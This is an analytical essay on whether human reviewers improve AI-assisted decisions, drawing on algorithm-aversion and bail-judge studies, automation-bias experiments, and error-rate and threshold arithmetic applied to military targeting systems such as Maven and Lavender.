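In 1989 the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl asked why clinicians made so little use of formulas that predicted better than they did. Their article, *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, answers several objections. Some clinicians held that group statistics say nothing about an individual, a belief that Grove and Meehl later disputed with their example of the two revolvers. Others thought it dehumanising to treat people as numbers, though a patient may well care more that a diagnosis is right than that it is personal. Many trusted their own experience. The three psychologists replied that clinicians seldom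 find out how their predictions turned out, so experience can raise their confidence without improving their accuracy.

Experiments on the causes came much later. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) suspected that people lose faith in a formula once they see it make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how real former students had ranked in their class, using facts such as test scores, work experience and interview quality. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

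One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw their errors. A second group saw the model's forecasts and errors, a third saw both its errors and their own, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it do better than they did. The model outperformed the people in all five studies, so choosing their own forecasts was likely to cost them money.

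In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the opposite, that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. They asked 202 people to guess from a photograph the weight of a man who weighed 164 pounds. They then showed them an estimate of 163 pounds, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people, and let them guess again. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. Both groups gave too little weight to advice that was only one pound off.

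The two findings are compatible. Most of Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and they were responding to advice from an algorithm or from other people, whereas Dietvorst's were choosing between a model and themselves. Logg and colleagues point out that even in the 2015 studies, people who had no experience of the model chose it more often than they chose a human forecaster. In Logg's own experiments, the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among national security professionals who made forecasts for a living, who relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

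This is a problem for an army that wants people to supervise its weapons, since the supervisors will be professionals and will sooner or later see the machine fail. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This remedy is useful where the algorithm deserves to be used. But if a slight adjustment is enough to make people comfortable, a supervisor's feeling of control is poor evidence of how much control he has.

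### Which reasons for resistance are sound

Some of this resistance is a mistake. Suppose a model is badly wrong four times in fifteen, and a human judge is badly wrong six times in fifteen. A person who goes back to the judge because of the model's errors has compared the model with perfection instead of with the judge.

It can still be reasonable to lose more confidence in software than in a person after the same mistake. A soldier who mistakes a pipe for a rocket launcher may not do so again, but a program will probably repeat the error with the next pipe, on every drone that runs it. One failure can also reveal a fault that the tests missed. These reasons hardly applied to Dietvorst's participants, because nobody can forecast a student's career exactly and the model's errors were within the expected scatter. It is also reasonable to resist a machine's advice when one knows a relevant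 fact that it lacks, or when its designers optimised it for a different goal from one's own.

Moral discomfort is harder to classify. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, reports nine studies of decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People disliked having a machine make such decisions even when the outcome was good, partly because they thought that machines cannot fully think or feel. Bigman and Gray tried remedies such as limiting the machine to giving advice, but found the aversion difficult to eliminate. Because people object even when the machine gets a good result, their objection does not rest on a mistake about error rates, and better error rates will not answer it. It could still be a prejudice, but whether it is depends on moral arguments about who may decide to kill, which a survey of what people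 dislike cannot settle.

### When a veto helps

The broken-leg case is the natural argument for letting a person overrule the machine. Meehl replied that people must be right in more than half of their overrides to improve accuracy. This is harder when the machine is more accurate. In 1989 he, Dawes and Faust added that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula seem to find too many exceptions.

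Suppose a machine classifies 1,000 men as combatants or civilians, and a reviewer checks each answer and can reverse it. She corrects 80 per cent of the machine's errors. She also reverses 4 per cent of its correct answers, because she sometimes wrongly believes that a case has an exceptional feature the machine missed.

| Machine's errors per 1,000 | Errors she corrects | Errors she introduces | Errors after review |
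|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 32 | 72 |
| 50 | 40 | 38 | 48 |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 42 |

The same reviewer, equally perceptive in each case, cuts a poor machine's errors by almost two thirds, barely changes a decent machine's and quadruples a very good machine's. She improves accuracy only when *h* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the machine's error rate, *h* is the share of its errors she catches and *f* is the share of its correct answers she reverses. If the machine errs once in a hundred cases, she must reverse fewer than about 0.8 per cent of its correct answers to improve accuracy.

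That calculation counts all errors equally, and we should not do that when judging a veto over attacks. Suppose the 1,000 cases in the last row are all attacks that the machine proposes, ten of them on civilians, and that the reviewer can refuse an attack but cannot order one. After her review, the army attacks two civilians instead of ten and lets about 40 combatants go. The number of errors rises from 10 to about 42. But for someone who thinks a civilian's death is nineteen times as bad as a combatant's escape, saving eight civilians would justify up to 152 escapes. About one in six of her refusals saves a civilian, and with that weighting one in twenty would be enough.

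A reviewer can therefore be less accurate than the machine and still be useful, provided that she can stop an attack but not start one. The argument from accuracy does not account for this because it compares error rates. The reviewer is less useful when holding fire is itself dangerous. A sailor who refuses to shoot down a real incoming missile may lose the ship, so a reviewer in that job needs to be right much more often.

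### How bail judges use their discretion

Judges in many American courts see an algorithm's recommendation, which they may ignore, before they decide whether to release a defendant until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines what happened when judges in a large mid-Atlantic city ignored the recommendation. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or getting arrested again. By law, the judges were supposed to consider only that risk, so it is fair to evaluate their decisions by it.

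*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that judges overrode 12 per cent of algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain them.

A fair comparison was difficult for two reasons. First, a strict judge releases only the safest defendants and so sees less misconduct, whether or not she is good at telling risky defendants from safe ones. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Second, nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers could estimate this because the court assigned defendants to judges almost at random, so lenient judges released the kind of people whom strict judges detained.

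On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges resembled the others in age, politics and years on the bench, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. Their use of information the algorithm did not have set them apart. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state.

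The weaker judges also became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had allegedly committed a serious violent crime. Their release rate fell by roughly 12 percentage points at its lowest, with no detectable improvement in misconduct. The better judges showed no such reaction. A soldier whose friend died in an ambush last week has far stronger reasons to see the next stranger as a threat than a judge who has heard such a case.

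Some people do notice real exceptions that an algorithm misses, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that a skilled judge working with an algorithm can outperform the algorithm alone. But such judges are hard to identify. Seniority did not predict which judges had this skill, and the researchers needed years of court records to find them. An army that rarely learns whether the people it killed were combatants would struggle to identify which of its officers have it.

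Recommendations can also change decisions without making anyone better informed. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge expects from a decision, perhaps because a judge who follows it will receive less blame if things go badly. Public pressure has a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to their earlier behaviour. Misconduct by defendants barely changed. A targeting officer who expects trouble for refusing a recommended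 strike, and none for approving it, has a comparable reason to approve.

### Accepting wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, respond to advice in a military setting. Participants had to identify aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's from features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft, each for seven or ten seconds. A supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then offered an identification that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In most rounds, participants could then change their answer.

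Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an algorithm, people who knew least about AI switched in about 20 per cent of cases. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge made people overconfident in the machine.

I don't think those rates measure automation bias, because they include switches to the right answer as well as to the wrong one. The participants also had good reason to take advice, since they did little better than guessing. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, and guessing would have given 2.5.

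The follow-up by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin addresses both problems. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier sample who had been to university. This time they isolated the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong and an attentive person could see that it was. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, a detail that made almost no difference to the civilians.

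Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were at an American academy and took the test in 2025, while the civilians came from nine countries and took it in 2022. The cadets had also done much better in practice, with 77 per cent correct against 52, although the estimates account for that difference. Training did not seem to make the cadets readier to accept good advice. Both groups failed to follow correct advice at almost the same rate, about 45 per cent of all the trials examined, but this measure does not distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

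Even 8.3 per cent is a high rate for errors that a person could see by looking. The cadets were also not under fire, and they had not been reviewing pictures for ten hours. Experience may not protect people from relying too much on automation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which inexperienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's reading of a mammogram, but it also cites a study in which experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems that the automation had failed to flag. The West Point experiment could not test for such omissions, because every participant who could revise an answer had first received advice.

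Careful checking is probably harder in real targeting. In an account reported by GZERO Media (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was at first sceptical of the US military's Maven system but came round to it. He then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little information about why the system had flagged them. One case can't establish how common this is, but it shows that a person can have formal authority over every decision and still leave most of them to the system.

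### People and machines together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences in standard deviations so that results on different tasks could be compared. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a targeting officer usually does, the combination did 0.27 worse than the better of the two.

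When people were better than the AI to begin with, combining the two improved on both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

In one study, for example, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, while people managed 55 per cent. With the AI's help, people reached 69 per cent, which was much better than they did alone but still worse than the AI. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. Across the experiments, telling people how confident the AI was or giving them its explanation made no significant difference to the results.

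This is considerable support for the fourth premise, because the argument from accuracy assumes that the machine is better than the people, and adding people did harm when that was true. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the AI in them is long out of date, and the results varied enormously between experiments. Many of the participants were students or online workers. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's answer. Few experiments gave the person and the AI different tasks, and the meta-analysis did not test whether a one-sided veto prevents enough of the worst errors to justify its drawbacks.

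Newer research has looked at ways of combining answers that don't give one person the last word. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups containing both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three diagnosticians are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases. A majority of them will be wrong in only 2.8 per cent of cases if their errors are independent, but in 10 per cent if all three fail on the same cases. A person who adopts the machine's answer before forming her own repeats its errors, so the benefit of independent errors is lost.

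A hospital can often wait for several opinions. An army might be able to wait too if it plans to strike a target next week, but probably not if the target will be gone in a minute.

Another approach is to give people and machines the parts of a task that each does best. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance, and the average result was positive but too uncertain to establish a benefit. Figures attributed to a US Army test look much better, with AI alone scoring about 44 per cent, people alone about 85 per cent, and people whom the AI told where to look over 95 per cent. But neither the date of the test nor what it counted as a correct answer is established, so the figures are little more than an illustration. If they measured the share of real targets found, for example, they would not show how many civilians the searchers wrongly flagged.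 The AI in these figures was also much worse than people, which is the case in which the older experiments found that combinations work, so the figures do not show what happens when the machine is better.

A 2025 US Air Force exercise tested strike planning rather than target identification, but it shows how AI's speed can shift people's work from making plans to checking them. Human staff produced three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, 2025). Not all of the plans were usable. Major General Robert Claude said a plan might, for example, pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He concluded that people would have to check such plans for the foreseeable future.

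An experienced officer who knows the weather can catch that mistake when she reviews the plans. But at two minutes for each of the ten plans, her review takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three plans from scratch. Commanders who bought the system for its speed will be tempted to shorten the review.

### What a reviewer needs

Time is the easiest requirement to quantify. By Manson's account, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the US military added large language models to it and about 5,000 afterwards, or one every 17 seconds. Giving each target one minute of one person's attention would take 83 hours of work a day, or about ten people working eight-hour shifts without a break. A minute is very little time to decide whether somebody should die. CSET notes that the XVIII Airborne Corps has used Maven to do with 20 people what took 2,000 in 2003, and some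 of the staff it no longer needs might have noticed a mistake.

An army could keep making decisions quickly where delay would kill people and slow down elsewhere, for example by taking an extra hour to decide whether to attack a building that has stood in the same place for thirty years.

Time is of little use to a reviewer who has only the information the machine used. If the screen shows a red box around a man and the word "combatant", she has nothing to check the label against. The better bail judges had something to add because they had information the algorithm lacked. For a targeting officer, that could mean a second sensor, a recent report from someone near the site, or a colleague who has not seen the recommendation. The additional source has to draw on different underlying information, because outdated intelligence, the likely cause of the strike on the Minab girls' school in Iran,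 would mislead both a person and a machine that relied on it. It would also help if the reviewer recorded her own identification before seeing the machine's, as participants in the aircraft experiments did, so that she could compare the two.

The third requirement is the power to refuse. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, asks governments to give commanders and operators the training, time, authority and institutional support they need to evaluate recommendations instead of simply approving them. Formal authority is not enough if officers who refuse too often lose their posts, or if a commander judges the unit by the number of targets it strikes. If the reviewer runs out of time, the weapon should hold fire unless waiting is the greater danger. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*,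 reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

An army can test whether its reviewers meet these conditions. During exercises, it can insert recommendations it knows to be wrong, give reviewers the same time and information they would have in war, and count how many of these they refuse. It should also count how many sound recommendations they refuse. These counts give *h* and *f* in the earlier calculation. Together with the machine's error rate, they would show whether the person with the last word is improving the decisions or only approving what the machine recommends.

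## What an error rate says about a targeting system

To work out whether reviewers improve on a machine, an army also has to know how often the machine is wrong, and a single percentage is not enough. A system can beat people on a test and then wrongly flag several times as many civilians in the field, even if it has not got worse, because the mix of people it examines may have changed. This matters for the first two premises of the argument from accuracy, that the machine errs less often than people and that its errors are no worse than theirs.

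### From the test set to the town

Sensitivity is the share of combatants that a system flags, and specificity is the share of civilians that it leaves unflagged. Anyone deciding whether to fire on a flagged person also needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are combatants.

Suppose a machine correctly identifies 95 per cent of combatants (its sensitivity) and 95 per cent of non-combatants (its specificity), while a team of analysts correctly identifies 85 per cent of combatants and 99 per cent of non-combatants. An army tests both on 1,000 recorded cases, half of them combatants. The machine gets 950 right and the team 920, so the machine's overall accuracy is 95 per cent and the team's is 92. The army then uses both in a town of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are combatants.

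| In the town | Machine | Human team |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants flagged, out of 100 | 95 | 85 |
| Civilians wrongly flagged, out of 9,900 | 495 | 99 |
| All errors, including missed combatants | 500 | 114 |
| Share of flagged people who are combatants | 16% | 46% |

Sensitivity and specificity are the same as in the test, but the base rate, the share of combatants among the people examined, has fallen from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. If *s* is sensitivity, *c* specificity and *b* the base rate, the share of flagged people who are combatants is *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)). When *b* is small enough, wrongly flagged civilians (the second term of the denominator) far outnumber correctly flagged combatants (the first).

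The machine misclassifies 5 per cent of people, whatever share of them are combatants. If that share is *b*, the team misclassifies 0.15*b* + 0.01(1 − *b*). The two error rates are equal when *b* is about 29 per cent, so the machine makes fewer errors than the team only when the share of combatants is higher than that, which may be the case in a trench but will rarely be the case in a town.

In this town, the machine finds ten more combatants than the team and wrongly flags 396 more civilians. An army that fired on everyone flagged should prefer the machine only if it thought letting one combatant escape was worse than killing about 40 civilians. An army that wanted to be 95 per cent sure someone was a combatant before firing could not act on flags from either the machine or the team. To meet that standard with the same sensitivity, the machine could wrongly flag only 5 of the 9,900 civilians,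 a specificity of 99.95 per cent.

Testers need to include many combatants because a handful is too few to measure sensitivity. But it is a mistake to apply the test's combined score to a place where the share of combatants is different.

A machine this unreliable can still be useful if people treat its flags as leads to investigate. Suppose the team checks the 590 flagged people against independent evidence, so that its errors are unrelated to the machine's. The team will correctly identify about 81 of the 95 combatants and mistake about 5 of the 495 civilians for combatants, so 94 per cent of the people left on the list will be combatants. If the team only rereads the phone records that led to the machine's errors, it may mistake most of the 495 civilians for combatants.

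An attack in Syria shows how better detection can do harm without such a check. In October 2019, US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the village of Barisha. The US military's Maven software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal error was in what people concluded from it.

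### How a threshold prices a life

Many systems give each person a score, and someone decides how high the score must be for the system to flag that person. Suppose the machine in the town scores everyone from 1 to 100, and the army can choose among three thresholds.

| Flag everyone who scores at least | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Extra civilians for each extra combatant |
|---|---|---|---|
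| 90 | 60 | 20 | |
| 80 | 80 | 120 | 5 |
| 70 | 95 | 495 | 25 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 15 combatants and 375 civilians to the list, or 25 civilians for each combatant. An officer who makes this change and has everyone on the list attacked is accepting that ratio, even if he has not calculated it. The whole list at a threshold of 70 contains only about five civilians for each combatant, but that average understates the harm of lowering the threshold, which depends on the people added.

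If the scores were reliable probabilities, commanders could work out the threshold from how bad they consider each kind of error, as with the man on the roof. Setting the threshold is a moral and legal decision that belongs with someone who has the authority to answer for it. On a screen, though, it may look like a technical setting, and a junior officer who needs a longer list can lower it.

### What officers said about Lavender

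In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) reported six Israeli intelligence officers' account of a system that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, the officers said, it marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants.

A senior officer identified as B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Superiors kept demanding more targets. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Another officer said he once added about 1,200 people, on his own initiative, to a system that tracked when targets were at home, because the number of attacks had fallen, and that "such decisions were not made at high levels".

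*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an outside analysis of Lavender by an international lawyer and a computer scientist, describes how such a score works. The method, positive-unlabelled learning, starts with some confirmed militants and a much larger population whose status nobody has established. The software scores people by how closely they statistically resemble the known militants. A score of 80 therefore need not mean an 80 per cent chance of being a militant. Developers also cannot measure specificity directly from such data, because the data contain no confirmed civilians.

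The examples of militants used to train Lavender may have been unreliable too. A source who worked with the training team told Abraham that the data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He thought this made the system more likely to pick out other civilians who communicated in similar ways.

#### Where the 10 per cent came from

According to the officers, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. It had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases, and the army then approved its sweeping use. Officers no longer had to examine the underlying intelligence on suspected junior militants. B. felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only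 that the target was a man, since a female target was probably a mistake.

The staff sampled people whom the system had already selected, so their figure means that one in ten of the people marked was not affiliated with Hamas. On a list of 37,000, that is 3,700 people marked in error. The figure doesn't mean that Lavender marked one in ten civilians, which would have been more than 220,000 people in a population of about 2.3 million. Wrongly marking 3,700 people in that population gives a specificity of about 99.8 per cent, so a system that examines a whole society can list thousands of the wrong people even when its specificity is nearly perfect.

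The true number may have been higher. The army reportedly lowered the threshold whenever it ran short of targets, which let weaker matches onto the list, so a rate measured at a higher threshold would no longer apply. The sample also could not show how many militants the system had missed. B. said most of the errors came from phones, for example when a militant had given his to a son or brother. Checking that the voice was male would not catch that case.

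B. nevertheless defended the system with an argument close to the argument from accuracy. He said that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". This is a serious reason to want a machine's assessment but a weaker reason to drop the check by a person, since the army could have kept a second analyst who had to look at separate evidence.

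#### The families in the house

The officers said that the army usually bombed these men at home, often at night, and used unguided bombs on the junior ones to save expensive munitions. Two of them said that in the first weeks the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. They said it had on several occasions authorised more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. According to B., the army later lowered the limit for junior militants to five, which made attacks difficult when whole families were at home, and then raised it again.

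An error rate for identifying targets covers only the deaths that the army would call mistakes. One officer gave the example of a house containing one militant and ten civilians. If the army bombs 100 such houses, killing everyone inside, and the system is wrong about ten of the marked men, the strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. Perfect identification would have cancelled ten strikes and saved 110 of those civilians. The other 900 would still have died, because the army knew or expected that they would be there and attacked anyway. Better identification therefore prevents about a ninth of the civilian deaths in this example, whereas Lewis's figures for Afghanistan suggested that it could prevent about half of civilian casualties there.

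### The army's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. Its statement (IDF, 2024), last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. Under IDF rules, a person's inclusion in the database cannot be the sole basis for an attack. An analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander must assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

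That last denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture an Israeli officer gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. By Abraham's account, the officer, who headed a military data science centre, described a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants and said the army had used it in 2021 to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. But he also stressed that people made the final decisions, which fits the IDF's version.

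Much of the dispute may be about the difference between rules and practice. The IDF cites directives requiring an independent examination, and the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of a war. Both could be accurate. In the town example, the IDF describes a team that checks each lead against other evidence, while the officers describe one that approves nearly the whole list. Records of how long reviewers spent on each name, and how many they rejected, would help to settle the dispute. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, concluded that the evidence suggested the army had put speed ahead of accuracy, but that nobody could fully verify the reports without access to the army's systems.

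Later evidence has strengthened the case against the tools but has not established how often they were wrong. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the Israeli military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The Jerusalem Post described a report that senior Israeli officers had debated whether AI recommendations had received enough scrutiny. *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) presents further testimony from people involved in the killing, gathered for a film named after the army's acronym for collateral damage. This testimony adds to the 2024 account but does not independently confirm it, because Abraham reported both.

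### Scoring the dead

Even an army that wanted to publish an honest error rate would have trouble calculating one. The calculation requires a record of who the dead were, and soldiers often don't know whom they have killed.

+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* shows how far one army's counts of dead militants can diverge. The investigation, conducted with Local Call and the Guardian, obtained figures from a classified Israeli database that tracked named militants. In May 2025 the database listed about 8,900 of them as dead, 7,330 with certainty and the rest as probable. Late in 2024, the army's Southern Command had estimated around 17,000, without a list of names. Intelligence sources attributed the higher number to commanders who reported dead civilians as militants, and one said that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after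 their death".

A battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 dead Palestinians as terrorists, though one of its officers testified that only two had been armed. An army that used such reports to score its targeting system would count a correct identification every time a soldier wrote "terrorist".

The database leaves out fighters whom the army could not name and people who fought without belonging to either armed group it covers. The army at first did not dispute the figures, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without explaining why. The 83 per cent in the title comes from comparing the named militants with all 53,000 deaths that Gaza's health ministry had recorded by then. Those deaths include bystanders and people killed in attacks that did not involve AI, so the figure is not an error rate for Lavender or any other system.

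#### The cases that nobody scores

The selective labels problem arises when a decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe. In the bail studies, nobody could see what a detained defendant would have done if released. In war, an army may investigate the people it attacks, but it seldom learns whether those it leaves alone were combatants. In the town, the army could at best discover that 95 of the 590 people flagged were combatants. Without investigating the other 9,410, it would not know that the machine had missed five, so it could calculate neither sensitivity nor specificity.

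Killing someone also destroys evidence of whether the prediction about him was right. A released defendant can prove a prediction wrong by turning up in court, but a roofer killed as a combatant can no longer show that he was a roofer. If the army then adds him to the training data as a confirmed combatant, the system will rate similar men as more likely to be combatants.

Angelova and colleagues could work around the missing outcomes because courts assigned cases to judges almost at random. An army should not decide at random whom to bomb, but it can draw a random sample of people from all levels of the score, including those well below the threshold, and have analysts who haven't seen the scores investigate them thoroughly. After a war it may also be able to compare its target lists with captured membership records. The names in the Israeli database reportedly came from such documents,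 although the journalists could not verify them.

#### Who counts as a combatant

Perfect information about what a man had done would not always settle whether an army could lawfully attack him. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito and Godsoe, 2026) explains that, under guidance the ICRC issued in 2009, a civilian's act must meet three conditions to count as taking a direct part in the fighting. One is that the act causes the harm directly, and lawyers still disagree about what that means.

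The IDF also treats members of an organised armed group as lawful targets, so the difficulty becomes deciding who counts as a member. One of Abraham's sources asked whether a man who helps Hamas without a salary counts, or one who left years ago.

The Lavender check tested for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than either legal category. Suppose 90 of 100 marked people are affiliated with Hamas, but 15 of those 90 are police officers or civil defence workers with no part in the fighting. By the check's criterion, the error rate is 10 per cent. A lawyer who regards those 15 as civilians would calculate 25 per cent from the same facts.

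### Fewer errors per strike, more strikes

An error rate gives the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, but the harm also depends on how many strikes there are. If an army makes 50 strikes and 10 per cent are wrong, it hits 5 wrong targets. If a better system cuts the rate to 4 per cent but lets the army make 1,000 strikes, it hits 40. At the lower rate, the army hits more wrong targets than before once it makes more than two and a half times as many strikes.

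The earlier comparison assumed 1,000 engagements each for soldiers and machines. The argument from accuracy therefore relies on an unstated assumption that giving the machine the decision will not lead the army to attack more often. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) argues that even a low margin of error would put thousands of civilian lives at risk when a system supplies targets at an unprecedented rate.

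Recent wars have come close to the larger of these numbers. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven can reportedly process 5,000 targets a day, far more than were struck, so finding targets probably no longer limited the number of strikes.

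The White House said that every target was a legitimate military one, although news organisations reported the destruction of civilian sites. Nobody has established an error rate for the campaign. If it were 4 per cent, 13,000 strikes would include 520 on wrong targets, and even 1 per cent would mean 130. Many of the targets were installations such as air defences, which should be easier to identify than individual militants. But a building can also be misidentified. US intelligence maps had not shown that the school in Minab was no longer part of a military base.

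The Israeli army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war in Gaza, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. That is about three times the daily rate of 2014, so the number of mistaken attacks per day would not fall even if the error rate dropped from 10 to 4 per cent. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an article accusing Israel of genocide, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that precision normally has this effect because accuracy makes force easier to justify, so armies use more of it.

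He supports this with an exchange at a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets so far. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army didn't have that many approved targets. On this reading, a lack of targets was limiting the bombing, and AI removed that limit.

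### Would the alternative have been worse?

The same exchange also supports an argument for using the machine. According to the newspaper account that Ben Daniel cites, Netanyahu answered that he did not care about targets and told the army to bring down buildings. If the alternative to a list of 5,000 suspects was to bomb 5,000 buildings with no suspect in them, an inaccurate list might have saved lives. One of Abraham's sources called low-ranking militants "garbage targets", but thought bombing them was more ethical than toppling high-rises simply for deterrence.

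But the officers' testimony suggests that many of these strikes would not otherwise have happened. B. said that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives and did not know who they were. In earlier wars, the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after a lengthy investigation of each. Without a system that could produce tens of thousands of names, the army would have had difficulty attacking junior militants at home on anything like this scale. It also attacked them with unguided bombs rather than more precise weapons.

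Another reply is that a faster campaign may end the war sooner. Suppose one army makes 50 strikes a day with a 10 per cent error rate, and another makes 1,000 a day with a 4 per cent error rate. The slower army hits 5 wrong targets a day and the faster one hits 40, so the faster army has to finish in less than an eighth of the time to hit fewer altogether. A fair comparison would also count deaths from hunger, disease and ground fighting. If a shorter war prevents some of those, the faster army could take more than an eighth of the time and still cause fewer deaths overall.

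Recent wars give little support to the hope that more strikes will shorten a war. The war with Iran was still going on almost nine months after its first day. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victury". In Gaza, according to +972 Magazine, American intelligence estimated that Hamas had recruited 15,000 operatives during the war, more than the 8,900 militants the Israeli database counted as dead. Neither case shows how long a slower campaign would have lasted, but an army that justifies more strikes by promising a shorter war should have evidence that they will shorten it.

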